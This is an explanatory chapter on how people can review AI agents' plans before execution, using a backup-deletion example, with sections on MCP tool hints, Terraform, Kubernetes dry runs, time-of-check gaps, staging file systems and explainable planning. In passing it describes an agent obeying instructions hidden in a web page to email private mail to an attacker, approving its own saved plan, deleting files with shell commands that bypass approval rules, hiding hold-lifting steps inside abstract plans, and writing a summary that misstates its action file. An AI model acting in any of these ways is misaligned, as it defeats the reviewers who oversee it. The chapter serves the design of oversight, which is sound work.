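A tool's maker can also supply annotations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the application that runs the agent, calls them. In a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, the protocol's maintainers describe four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to each tool. The last column shows how the company might set them for a tool that deletes one named backup from its own storage.

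| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Default | Backup deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | no | no |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | yes | yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | no | yes |
| `openWorldHint` | It interacts with outside entities | yes | no |

If a request to delete b417 times out, the executor can safely send it again, because repeating the request has no effect once the backup is gone. A tool that deletes "the oldest backup" would need "no" for `idempotentHint`, because a retry could delete a second backup.

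The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 tells developers to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. Ignoring untrusted annotations doesn't make the client less careful, since every default assumes the worst and an annotation can only make a tool look safer. The specification also requires the application to get the user's explicit consent before it calls any tool.

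The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts, and they recommend enforcing any condition that safety depends on by other means, such as access permissions or an isolated environment. Accurate hints can still help a client decide when to ask for confirmation, which was their most common use in March 2026. But many servers didn't supply them, and no client displayed them in its approval prompts.

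Hints about one tool also can't show what several tools could do together. An agent that can read private email, open web pages and send messages could follow instructions hidden in a page and send the email to an attacker, even if each tool's hints are accurate.

The deletion tool has the same four hints whether the agent calls it on b417 or on b502, which is under legal hold. The Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations is considering adding runtime annotations, which could warn about a particular call.

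## Previews that list the changes before they are made

Even a warning attached to the deletion of b502 would be a declared effect, one that a planner or a tool's maker asserts. A previewed effect is one that a program computes from the current state without making the change. If the agent writes "this will delete 288 backups", the records manager has to trust its count. A separate program could instead read the catalogue, work out what the agent's request would do and list the 288 names. She would then have to trust only that program and the catalogue, and she could search the list for b502.

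### Terraform's plan and apply commands

Companies use HashiCorp's program Terraform to set up servers, storage and other infrastructure. A user writes a configuration, a text describing the infrastructure they want. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `terraform plan` reads the current state of the existing infrastructure, compares it with the configuration, and proposes actions that would make the two match, but doesn't carry them out.

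Suppose the company's configuration has an entry for each backup. The agent removes 288 entries and adds a folder for reports. A simplified preview might look like this:

```
  # storage_backup.b417 will be destroyed
  - resource "storage_backup" "b417" {
      - size_gb = 40 -> null
    }
  ... 287 more ...

  # storage_folder.reports will be created
  + resource "storage_folder" "reports" {
      + address = (known after apply)
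    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 288 to destroy.
```

If the agent had removed the entry for b502 by mistake, the preview would list b502 among the objects to destroy. It wouldn't mark this as an error, because the configuration doesn't record legal holds.

According to phoenixNAP's *terraform plan Command*, "known after apply" marks values that the cloud provider assigns during the change, such as network addresses and generated identifiers. These values are usually harmless, but the manager can't check anything that depends on them.

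Other gaps are harder to see. Terraform can invoke an action, such as running a function on Amazon's servers. The plan can list the call, but not what the function's code will change. Like the PDDL plan, the Terraform plan would also show any backups that depend on b417 as unchanged. If someone runs the command with `-refresh=false`, Terraform ignores changes made outside Terraform, so the plan may be incomplete or wrong. A reviewer should therefore see the command and its options as well as the output.

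The second command, `terraform apply`, makes the changes. By default it computes a new plan, shows it and asks for approval. If the user has saved an earlier plan to a file with the `-out` option, they can pass that file to the command, and Terraform carries out the plan without asking. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the file as approval, even when the plan deletes things. An agent with permission to run the command could therefore approve its own plan. To prevent this, the company could restrict applying plans to an account that the agent can't use.

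People can't read the saved file directly, so reviewers inspect it with `terraform show`. It may contain passwords in plain text, which limits who should receive it. It also doesn't contain everything that execution depends on. A team that plans on one machine and applies on another should copy the whole working directory to the same location on the second machine, according to HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*.

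### Dry runs and diffs

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, offers a preview called a dry run. An early version ran on the user's computer and missed much of what the server would do. *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (Kubernetes, 2019) explains that the server fills in default values and that other programs connected to it may change the request. If the agent schedules the nightly clean-up through Kubernetes and leaves out the setting for overlapping runs, the server fills in a default that allows them. A preview computed without the server wouldn't show that default.

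In a Kubernetes server-side dry run, the request goes through every normal stage except the last, storing the result. The server returns the object it would have stored, although some generated values, such as identifiers and creation times, will probably differ in the real run. `kubectl diff` shows how that object differs from the existing one.

Some of the programs that check requests have side effects. The server rejects a dry run if the real request would trigger one of these programs. But it relies on the configuration of outside checking programs to identify which ones have side effects, so this preview still depends on declared effects.

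A dry run also doesn't start the program. According to the documentation for Knative, which runs on top of Kubernetes, no containers start during a dry run and the server doesn't contact external systems. For the nightly clean-up, a successful dry run would show that Kubernetes accepts the schedule, but not which backups the script would delete.

Dry runs require the same permissions as real requests, so an agent that produces its own previews can also make the changes unless something else stops it.

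Programmers more often approve a diff, a list of the lines an edit adds or removes in a file. A diff shows how the text will change, but not how the program will behave. If the agent changes `> 90` to `> 9` in the clean-up script, the diff shows a one-character change, while a list of what the script would delete might grow by hundreds of names.

*VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with AI agents, shows users the changed lines, with buttons to accept or reject them, and lets users try the changed site before deciding. For office documents, *StagedWorkspace* (2026) shows changes to a spreadsheet by row and cell and changes to a presentation by slide.

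### When the world changes after the preview

Computer scientists call the delay between checking a condition and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. HashiCorp warns that other changes during this gap can make an earlier plan inaccurate, and tells users to recheck the final plan.

Suppose the preview lists 288 backups to delete. Before the manager approves it, a lawyer puts backup b417 under legal hold, and three other backups become more than 90 days old. The executor could recompute the list, apply the saved list as is, or apply it only to backups that haven't changed. For the last method, the storage system gives each backup a version number that changes with every edit, and the saved list includes those numbers.

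| Method | Deletions | Deletes b417? | Deletes backups the manager never saw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the list | 290 | no | yes, three |
| Apply the saved list | 288 | yes | no |
| Check versions, hold recorded on the backup | 287 | no | no |
| Check versions, hold recorded only in the register | 288 | yes | no |

Recomputing the list spares b417 but deletes three backups that nobody reviewed. Terraform's default mode handles this by asking for approval of the new list, but a lawyer could add another hold while the manager is reading it. Applying the saved list follows the approved plan exactly, but it deletes b417, which is evidence.

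Checking versions works better, and Kubernetes supports it for updates. A client includes the version it last saw, and if the object has changed since, the server returns a conflict error instead of overwriting it. But Kubernetes updates objects one at a time, so a conflict on the hundredth leaves the first 99 changed. The plan should specify whether a conflict stops the remaining work.

The last row of the table shows how a version check can fail. If the hold exists only in the lawyers' register, b417 itself hasn't changed, so the storage system deletes it. The check has to cover everything the approval relied on. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), which considers evidence, policy and authority as well as data, requires that a successful check stay protected until the action that uses it. The company could include the register's version in the check, but then a new hold on any backup would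 block all 288 deletions. A better approach would be to look up each backup in the register immediately before deleting it, and to delete only approved backups that have no hold. This gives 287 deletions, all of which the manager has seen.

Even if each change passes its own check, the changes may not work together. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system that lets coding agents work on copies of files, gives the example of one agent renaming a function on line 1 while another adds a call to the old name on line 40. The edits touch different lines, so software can merge them, but the program no longer works. Aegis OS can therefore run a test on the merged copy before it changes the real files.

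AI agents leave a gap between checking something and acting on it even when no person reviews their work, because they take time to decide what to do next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, travel and banking tasks and found that 56 could go wrong if something changed between two of the agent's steps. Combining the check and the action in one tool cut the average delay between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. An automatic monitor that read only the tools' descriptions detected at most a quarter of the risky pairs of steps.

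Browser agents have a similar problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten agents on web pages that changed while the agent was thinking. In one task, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price then rose from $500 to $700. All ten agents sometimes acted on outdated information. Those that clicked at a screen position could hit an advertisement that had moved there. Agents that identified a button by its place in the page's code avoided that mistake but still missed price changes.

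Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents that ran just before it acted and stopped it if the page had changed. The agent failed in all 14 test cases without the check and in none with it, over ten runs of each case. A warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The check still left a gap of about 0.13 seconds in which the page could change unnoticed, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. It can also stop the agent for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the remaining gap by accepting a precondition along with an action and carrying out the action only if the precondition still holds.

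*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a July survey, lists only these two studies of the problem, and both concern delays of seconds. If an agent produces a preview in the morning and a manager approves it after lunch, much more can change, so the executor should check again after approval and as close as possible to each deletion.

### The Bybit theft

A preview can also be false from the start. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

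Bybit required several employees to sign each transfer from its offline wallet through an outside company's web interface, which attackers had altered. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the interface displayed a legitimate transaction while the employees signed a different one, and they didn't verify the full details on the separate device that held their keys. Requiring several signatures gave little protection because every signer relied on the same false display.

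A digital signature covers one particular transaction. Bybit's signers had validly signed the one that emptied the wallet, so a check that the executed transaction matched the signed one would have passed. But the transaction they signed differed from the one shown on the screen.

The same thing could happen with the backups if the agent writes both the summary that the manager reads and the file that the executor runs. Through malice or a bug, the summary might list 288 deletions when the file contains 300. To prevent this, a program that the agent can't alter should generate the summary from the file itself. It should also compute a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the file does. The executor then refuses any file whose hash differs from the one recorded at approval. Terraform's saved plans allow something similar if the manager runs `terraform show` herself on the file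 she is approving, rather than relying on output pasted into a chat by the agent, which could have changed it.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests that the exchange could have simulated the transaction before signing, checked the raw data instead of the interface, or delayed large withdrawals. The simulation would have to run outside the compromised interface, or the attackers could falsify its result too. Few people can read raw data, as with a list of 64-character identifiers.

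In May 2026, a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched a standard for readable descriptions of transactions. Bruikman (2026) explains in *Clear Signing* that these descriptions accompany the transaction but aren't part of it. Independent reviewers therefore check their accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. The descriptions make transactions much easier to understand, but the signer now relies on the reviewers.

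### Actions that have no faithful preview

A program can show the exact text and recipients of an email before sending it, but it can't show what the reply will be. If the agent's next step is to ask the lawyers whether it may delete b417, every later step depends on their answer. A call to an outside service is often just as hard to preview, because the company can't see the service's code or data and the service may not offer a dry run.

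*Atomix* (2026), a system for managing the effects of agents' tools, uses the example of an agent booking a trip. The agent can get a flight hold refunded and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't unsend a confirmation email. A plan that lists these as three similar steps hides how easily each can be undone, which is the difference that matters most for approval.

Simulation, where the agent acts on a model of the service, can substitute for a preview. Its results are only as accurate as the model. For example, if a simulated storage system blocks the deletion of held backups, the agent's script would look safe even if the real system would delete them.

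A staging copy gives a more realistic preview, because the company runs the actual script on a copy of its catalogue. But the copy can go out of date, and the company has to stop the script from emailing real customers or using real accounts. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that outside services should offer agents lightweight private copies to experiment on, along with a way to merge the results. Most services weren't built for this and offer no real way to undo changes.

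Reversible execution makes the change in a way that can be undone. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) found that recording each edit isn't enough for this. Its agent logged the edits it made with its own tools, but commands it ran could change other files without being logged. The developers therefore added a snapshot of the project's files at every step that changed any of them.

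*Cordon* (2026) combines these methods. The agent's changes to local files are reversible, while messages and other outside effects wait in a queue until the whole set of changes has passed the system's checks. After releasing an outside effect, the system can only record it or try to compensate for it, for example by sending a correction. The delay also means that an agent can't get an answer to a question that is still in the queue. Even simple rollback mechanisms are uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found them in only 27 of 435 works.

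### Reviewing an agent's changes on a staging copy

Coding agents are the best-studied case, since most of their changes are to files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Many products asked users to approve a command without showing its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. Uninformative prompts contributed to the misuse in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

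In the versions Zhong and colleagues examined, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot required the user's approval by default before editing project files with their built-in tools, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor didn't. The approval rules didn't cover shell commands, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could often use `rm` instead.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that puts every change in a staging area, however the agent makes it. The agent sees the changed files as if they were real and gets a list of changes after each command. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them, which the agent can't do itself. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens files in places the user hasn't already allowed.

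YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. In one of these, a script deleted the source code after copying it elsewhere, which the agent took to be part of deploying a program.

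In those three tasks the changes were still in the staging area, so a user could have rejected them. But a program answered the prompts in these tests, and nobody measured whether a person would have spotted the problem. A plausible explanation from the agent might make a person less likely to spot it.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, while the average number of interruptions fell from 0.9 per task to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4. The interruption figures cover only permission requests during the task and leave out the time a user would spend reading the changes at the end. Staging reduces interruptions but leaves more for the user to catch in that final review, and these results don't measure how well people read diffs.

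## How much detail a plan should show

The records manager could read all 288 delete commands before approving them, but she would probably be skimming by the fiftieth. A planner can shorten the plan by replacing many specific steps with a few general ones. She then has less to read, but she needs to know what the general steps allow.

### Abstract, vague and incomplete steps

An abstract step stands for a known set of refinements, the more specific sequences of actions that can carry it out. "Retire b417" was abstract in the HDDL example because the domain listed exactly two methods for it. "Deal with b417" would be vague because nobody could say whether moving the backup to cheaper storage counts. If a step is abstract, a program can test whether a particular sequence of actions is one of its refinements.

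Leaving details out of a step is harmless if the manager would accept every way of carrying it out. The omission is misleading if those ways differ in something that matters to her and the plan doesn't mention the difference. For example, a step that says only "delete" doesn't show whether the deletion would override a legal hold.

The clean-up plan could appear at any of three levels:

| Level | What the plan contains | Errors the manager can see | Errors she can't see |
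|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Delete every backup over 90 days old that isn't under legal hold" | A wrong cut-off, or no exception for holds | A backup that breaks the rule |
| Groups | "Delete 170 web-server, 96 email and 22 payroll backups" | A group that nobody should touch, or a surprising number | Which payroll backups will go |
| Commands | 288 commands, each with a name and a setting for holds | A command for b502, or one with the override on | The rule behind the list |

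If the planner has failed to account for legal holds, the one-sentence rule makes this fairly obvious. In the full list, all 300 commands would look ordinary, and the reviewer would have to compare them with the register to find the problem. But even when the rule is correct, the list can wrongly include b502, so software should use the catalogue and the register to check that every command fits the rule.

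### Refining an abstract plan

Planning researchers first used abstraction to make searches faster. Sacerdoti's *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (1974) presented ABSTRIPS, a modified version of STRIPS that first solves a simplified problem, ignoring the less critical preconditions, and then adds detail level by level.

In the PDDL example with three backups, ABSTRIPS might treat `vault-open` as a detail. The abstract plan is then to delete b417 and b502. At the next level, the planner considers `vault-open` again and finds that this precondition isn't met for the first deletion, so it inserts `(open-vault)` before that step. The second deletion needs no repair because the vault is still open. Each repair is a small planning problem that is usually much easier to solve than the whole problem.

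This works well if the planner can deal with each detail separately. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* found that the program implicitly relies on this assumption and can make planning less efficient when it is false.

Some abstract plans can't be turned into concrete plans that work. Suppose the company can free enough space by deleting backups either from the vault or from an ordinary disk, but nobody remembers the code for the vault. A planner that ignores the code as a detail may choose the vault, find at the next level of detail that it can't be opened, and have to go back and choose the disk. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the problem has a concrete solution, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a concrete one.

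In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call this a strong requirement that hierarchies often fail to meet. They describe a hierarchy by the probability p that the planner can refine an abstract plan to the next level, so the requirement corresponds to p = 1. In experiments they cite, abstraction made search more efficient only when most abstract plans could be refined, and sometimes made it less efficient when they couldn't.

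If the property doesn't hold, the manager may approve an outline that the planner can't carry out. The planner should then submit the new outline for approval, because her approval of deletions from the vault doesn't cover deletions from the disk.

### Why a refinable plan can still be unsafe

Even if the property holds, it guarantees only that an acceptable outline has at least one refinement that reaches the goal. That refinement may include actions the manager would never have approved.

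Suppose the company's domain allows `delete` only for backups that aren't under hold, but also contains an action that lifts a hold. If the abstract level ignores holds, the planner can propose deleting all 300 old backups. It can always refine this plan by inserting twelve actions that lift the holds, so the downward refinement property is satisfied, but the company loses its evidence. The manager saw the 300 deletions in the outline but not the twelve actions that allowed the planner to delete the backups under hold.

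*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) defines a stricter relation called sound abstraction. A mapping assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level condition to each high-level fact. If the high-level and low-level descriptions match closely enough, conclusions about what the high-level actions require and achieve remain true when the agent carries them out. But, as with the PDDL domain, these conclusions don't cover legal holds if the high-level description has no term for them.

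### Bounding what an abstract step can do

A reviewer can learn more from an abstract step if it comes with a description of where its refinements can lead. *Angelic Semantics for High-Level Actions* (Marthi, Russell and Wolfe, 2007) describes an abstract step h by the set R of states in which some refinement of h can end when started from state s. For a whole abstract plan, R is the set of states in which some refinement of the plan can end.

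The semantics is "angelic" because the planner chooses the refinement and will choose in its own interest. One refinement out of a thousand that reaches the goal is enough for the planner, but a manager who doesn't trust the planner's choice needs to know about the other 999.

Working out R exactly could mean going through every refinement, so Marthi and colleagues use two approximations. The inner bound L contains only states that some refinement can definitely reach, and the outer bound U contains every state that any refinement might reach:

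L ⊆ R ⊆ U

Let G be the set of goal states and F the set of forbidden states. The planner wants to know whether some refinement reaches the goal, which means that R and G have a state in common. If L and G share a state, that state is also in R, so the answer is yes:

L ∩ G ≠ ∅ ⇒ R ∩ G ≠ ∅

The manager wants to know whether every refinement avoids ending in a forbidden state. The inner bound can't establish this, because it may leave out the refinement that does the damage. She needs the outer bound:

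U ∩ F = ∅ ⇒ R ∩ F = ∅

The bounds can also reveal problems with a plan. If U contains no goal state, no refinement of the plan can reach the goal. If L contains a forbidden state, the planner has at least one harmful refinement available.

Suppose the abstract step is "delete the old backups", and the delete command can either skip held backups or override the holds. R contains two states, one with 288 backups gone and one with all 300 gone. An inner bound containing only the first state is enough to prove that the planner can reach its goal. A simple outer bound might be "the 288 are gone, and any of the twelve held backups may be gone too". This covers 2¹² = 4,096 states, and in 4,095 of them at least one held backup is gone. So the manager can't rule out the loss of evidence, even though the planner can prove that its plan works.

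If the plan fixes the setting that skips held backups, the outer bound can shrink to the single state with 288 gone, and she can approve the step without reading the commands. If nobody updates the bound, it will still include the other 4,095 states and cause a false alarm. A loose outer bound is safe but can lead her to reject good plans.

These bounds describe only where a refinement ends. Suppose the agent lifts the twelve holds, reorganises the storage and then restores the holds. Every hold is in place at the end, but for several minutes another program could have deleted the evidence. To rule this out, the manager needs another bound, V, which contains every state that any refinement passes through, including the last. If V ∩ F = ∅, no refinement enters a forbidden state.

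A planner's outer bound is only a claim until somebody checks it. In a small domain, software can check it by going through the refinements. The company can also enforce the bound by giving the agent an account that can't lift or override holds.

### Matching the detail to the reader

The manager can see from a bound what a step can do, but she may also want to know why the planner chose it. How much detail she needs then depends on what she already knows. In *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) developed a method that estimates what a user already knows from the question she asks.

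In their example, a rover on Mars plans to visit its base, recharge, drive to a rock and take a sample. A user with little technical knowledge asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. That would work if sampling didn't need a battery charge above 75%, so the user probably doesn't know about this requirement, and the rover explains only that. An engineer might ask why it doesn't drive to the rock and charge from its solar cells there. The engineer has already taken the battery into account, so the rover explains that its solar panels aren't activated.

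The method starts with simplified domain models, each of which leaves out different facts. It finds the least detailed models in which the user's alternative would succeed, then looks for the facts that make the alternative fail in all of them while changing the user's model the least. Those facts will also make it fail for a user who knows more. In tests on a rover domain with four alternatives to refute, this explanation changed about 11 entries in the user's model on average. Explaining everything the user might not have known would have changed 193.

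In the backup example, the manager might ask why the agent isn't deleting b502, which is 200 days old, and learn that it is under legal hold. But if the agent has wrongly included b502 in the deletions and she doesn't know about the hold, the plan will look right to her, and she won't propose an alternative for the method to explain.

Sreedharan and colleagues had 28 students play a puzzle game to test whether less detailed explanations help. The students had to push a box to a target without being told what each action required, and received an explanation after every invalid move. The 14 who saw simplified explanations took 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for those who saw full ones. They also rated their workload lower, at 8.4 against 10.1 on a 20-point scale. The groups were small and the paper gives no statistical test, so chance could explain the differences. The method's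 main purpose is to match explanations to each person's expertise, which the experiment didn't do.

The same three researchers ran a larger study for *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025). They recruited 180 people to read an explanation of why a trip to board a flight would take more than an hour, then work out how to speed it up. The explanation had six versions, with 30 people assigned to each. The table compares the simplest version with the full model, excluding people who ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions.

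| | Simplest version | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of explanation | 1,493 characters | 4,596 characters |
| People remaining, out of 30 | 27 | 21 |
| People with a correct answer | 22 | 18 |
| Average time for a correct answer | 238 seconds | 394 seconds |
| People satisfied with the explanation | 85% | 90% |

The simplified explanation clearly saved time, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. Among participants who stayed in the study, 81% of those given the simplest version answered correctly, compared with 86% of those given the full model. But more people dropped out of the full-model group, perhaps because the text was too much for them. Counting everyone recruited, 73% of the simplest-version group and 60% of the full-model group answered correctly. Of the six versions, the full model had the most satisfied readers, so a company that asked its reviewers which format they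 liked could easily choose the slower one.

Content mattered as well as length. Two of the other versions were almost equally long, but one described actions irrelevant to the question and the other followed the trip further. With the irrelevant actions, people took 370 seconds on average, and 24 of 27 answered correctly. They were faster with the longer trip, averaging 249 seconds, but only 17 of 24 answered correctly.

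People also simplify when they explain plans, though they don't always keep the right details. Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), asked 20 people why one plan was worse than another or why a problem had become unsolvable. In 94% of the 160 explanations, people picked out particular features of the problem, such as a weight limit on a bridge. But 48 of the 265 features they mentioned had no effect on the difference. For instance, several people blamed a delay on a satellite having to switch on a second instrument, although the satellite could do that while busy with something else.

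### Plans that expand

An expandable plan keeps all the levels and shows some of them at first. The clean-up might look like this, with a plus sign beside each closed group:

```
Delete backups over 90 days old, except those under hold   288
  [+] Web servers                                          170
  [+] Email                                                 96
  [-] Payroll                                               22
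        delete b388    only copy of last year's payroll
        ... 21 more
```

The simplest design shows every reviewer the same level of detail. This makes plans easy to compare, and it may be enough for a routine job with one kind of reviewer. But a manager and an engineer need different details, so a level that suits one often won't suit the other.

If a plan can be expanded on request, each user can choose how much detail to see. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) proposed this for robots, which would give a short explanation first and more detail if the user asked. Claude Code does something similar when it lists the phases of a workflow and offers the raw script. But the detail has to exist before anyone can open it. *HEXAR* (2026), a design in which specialised programs answer questions about different parts of a robot, acknowledges that the explanations may be only as good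 as the information the robot makes available.

The reviewer also has to know where to look. Suppose the list wrongly contains all 300 old backups and the manager opens ten entries at random. She has only about a 34% chance of seeing at least one of the twelve held backups. She could find all twelve by searching the list for every name in the register, but only if she knew that holds mattered.

A system can expand some steps automatically, before the user asks about them. A robot described in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) does this when its action would surprise the user. It has a list of the actions a user would expect next, and it explains any action that isn't on the list. If it is putting away a cup and goes to the dishwasher first, it explains that the door is closed and that it intends to open it. The list can differ between users. Surprise would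 be a poor trigger for the backups, though, because a manager who knows only that b502 is old would expect the agent to delete it and so would get no explanation.

Risk is a better trigger, but the rule has to be selective. "Open every irreversible step" would open all 288 deletions, and the manager would be reading the full list again. The Model Context Protocol's hint for destructive tools has the same weakness. A more useful rule would open a step if its outer bound includes a forbidden state, or if the step differs from its neighbours, for example by deleting an only copy or using another setting for holds. As with a form, somebody has to decide beforehand which states to forbid.

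In two user studies by Sreedharan and colleagues, participants worked faster with less detail, which gives some support for keeping the other steps closed. But they were solving a puzzle or answering questions about a correct explanation, which is easier than finding a mistake that nobody has mentioned. For a plan with permanent deletions, it seems wise to open the risky steps automatically and show the rest on request. A program separate from the planner should decide which steps are risky. Otherwise, a planner that had never read the register could leave b502 inside a closed group labelled "Email".

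## Explaining a plan to a reviewer who sees the world differently

Suppose the manager opens the payroll group and finds that the agent will copy each of its 22 backups to a second storage region, at $5 each, before deleting the originals. She can read every step, but she doesn't know why the company should spend $110 on copies of backups it wants to get rid of. An explanation has to give her a reason for choosing this plan over others, as well as describe the steps and how they fit together.

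Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, draw this distinction and list six questions that a planner should be able to answer:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do what I would have done?
3. Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan now?
6. Why don't I need to replan now?

The last two questions come up during execution, while the others can come up before approval. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is a poor answer to the first question, since it is true of almost any step. Fox and colleagues treat a question as an attempt to get a fact that the questioner lacks and believes the system has. A good answer therefore depends on what the questioner already knows. It is also a checkable claim about the plan and the domain model, not an account of what happened inside the planner.

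### Correcting the reviewer's model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that people need explanations because their model of a task differs from the planner's. In one example, a robot has to tuck in its arm before it drives, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this sees the tucking as wasted effort. Once she learns that driving requires a tucked arm, the same plan is the best one in her model too. Chakraborti and colleagues call this process model reconciliation.

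To define it, they write each model as a set of statements about the initial state, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. A correction either adds a statement that the planner's model contains or removes one that it doesn't contain. Let M_P be the planner's model and M_H the human reviewer's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The planner begins with a plan that is optimal in its own model:

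C(π, M_P) = C\*(M_P)

It then looks for a set of corrections that turns M_H into a model M′ in which the plan is optimal as well:

C(π, M′) = C\*(M′)

A set that achieves this is a complete explanation, and the smallest such set is a minimally complete explanation.

In the backups example, the manager's model might differ from the planner's in three ways:

- **Rule:** the agent may delete a payroll backup only if another copy will last seven years. She has never heard of this retention rule.
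- **Account:** the company has an account with an archive that charges $1 per copy. She thinks it has none.
- **Expiry:** the archive erases its copies after a year, so they don't satisfy the rule. She thinks they last.

The table shows the cheapest way to delete the 22 payroll backups in her model after different corrections. Deletion itself is free.

| Corrections she has accepted | Cheapest plan in her model | Is the agent's $110 plan optimal? |
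|---|---|---|
| None | Delete without copying, $0 | no |
| Rule | Copy to the second region, $110 | yes |
| Rule, account | Copy to the archive, $22 | no |
| Rule, expiry | Copy to the second region, $110 | yes |
| Rule, account, expiry | Copy to the second region, $110 | yes |

The retention rule alone is the minimally complete explanation, so the agent can use it to justify the extra $110. But if the manager later hears about the archive account, she will think the agent could have satisfied the rule for $22. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest complete explanation that no further correction can overturn. Here it consists of the rule and the expiry, so the agent can leave out the account.

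The program finds a minimally complete explanation by starting from the reviewer's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on until the plan is optimal in the corrected model. Among sets of the same size, it first tries corrections to actions that appear in the planner's plan or in the one the reviewer would expect. It finds a minimally monotonic explanation by starting from the planner's model and working back towards the reviewer's, looking for the largest set of differences that can safely remain. The explanation then consists of all the other differences.

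Chakraborti and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation, minimally complete and minimally monotonic, on three standard planning domains. They created the human's model by randomly deleting parts of the planner's. In two of the domains, the models differed in ten places. Minimally complete explanations contained one to three corrections, and minimally monotonic ones contained one to five. In the third domain, the models differed in five places, and both kinds of explanation needed four or five corrections.

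The search can be slow because n differences allow up to 2ⁿ models, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one it tries. On one problem, the time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten.

The method also assumes that the planner has the reviewer's model in PDDL and that the reviewer can find the best plan in that model. The first assumption is rarely realistic. If the planner's copy of the manager's model wrongly includes the retention rule, the explanation won't mention the rule.

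### Asking for the alternative

The manager may already have another plan in mind and want to know what is wrong with it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, calls such an alternative a foil. When she asks "why copy b388?", she doesn't state a foil, but she probably means "rather than just deleting it".

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% were contrastive, of the form "why this rather than that?". The most common kind, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included a particular action.

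Their program answers such a question by trying the alternative. It turns the question into a constraint φ and adds it to the planning model Π, giving a restricted model Π × φ. The original planner solves the restricted problem, VAL checks the new plan against the original model, and the user sees the two plans side by side. She can then ask about either plan and add more constraints.

Suppose the manager asks why the agent copies backups to the second region instead of a third region that would charge $8 per copy. The program forbids copies to the second region and replans. The new plan costs 22 × $8 = $176, which is $66 more than the original. If she asks why the agent copies the payroll backups at all, the program forbids every copy, and the planner finds no plan because the retention rule then blocks the deletions.

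*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that "no plan found" can mean either that no plan exists or that the planner couldn't find one. When Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions automatically, the planner failed to answer 86 within the time limit, but it didn't prove any of those problems unsolvable. An interface that reported "impossible" in such a case would overstate the planner's result.

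Comparing plans can also leave out the reason that one is worse. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a user asks why one Mars rover, rather than the other, takes a rock sample. Forcing the swap lengthens the mission from 53 to 63 time units. But the user still can't see that the rover originally chosen has nothing else useful to do, because it can't reach the soil site and doesn't carry the right camera. Model reconciliation could supply those facts, so the two methods work well together.

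The planner can also include the action a user suggests without putting it to any use. If the manager insists on a copy in the third region, the planner might make one, erase it, and then copy the backup to the second region as before. Fox and colleagues describe this problem, and the later program by Krarup and colleagues doesn't guarantee that a suggested action will serve a purpose in the new plan.

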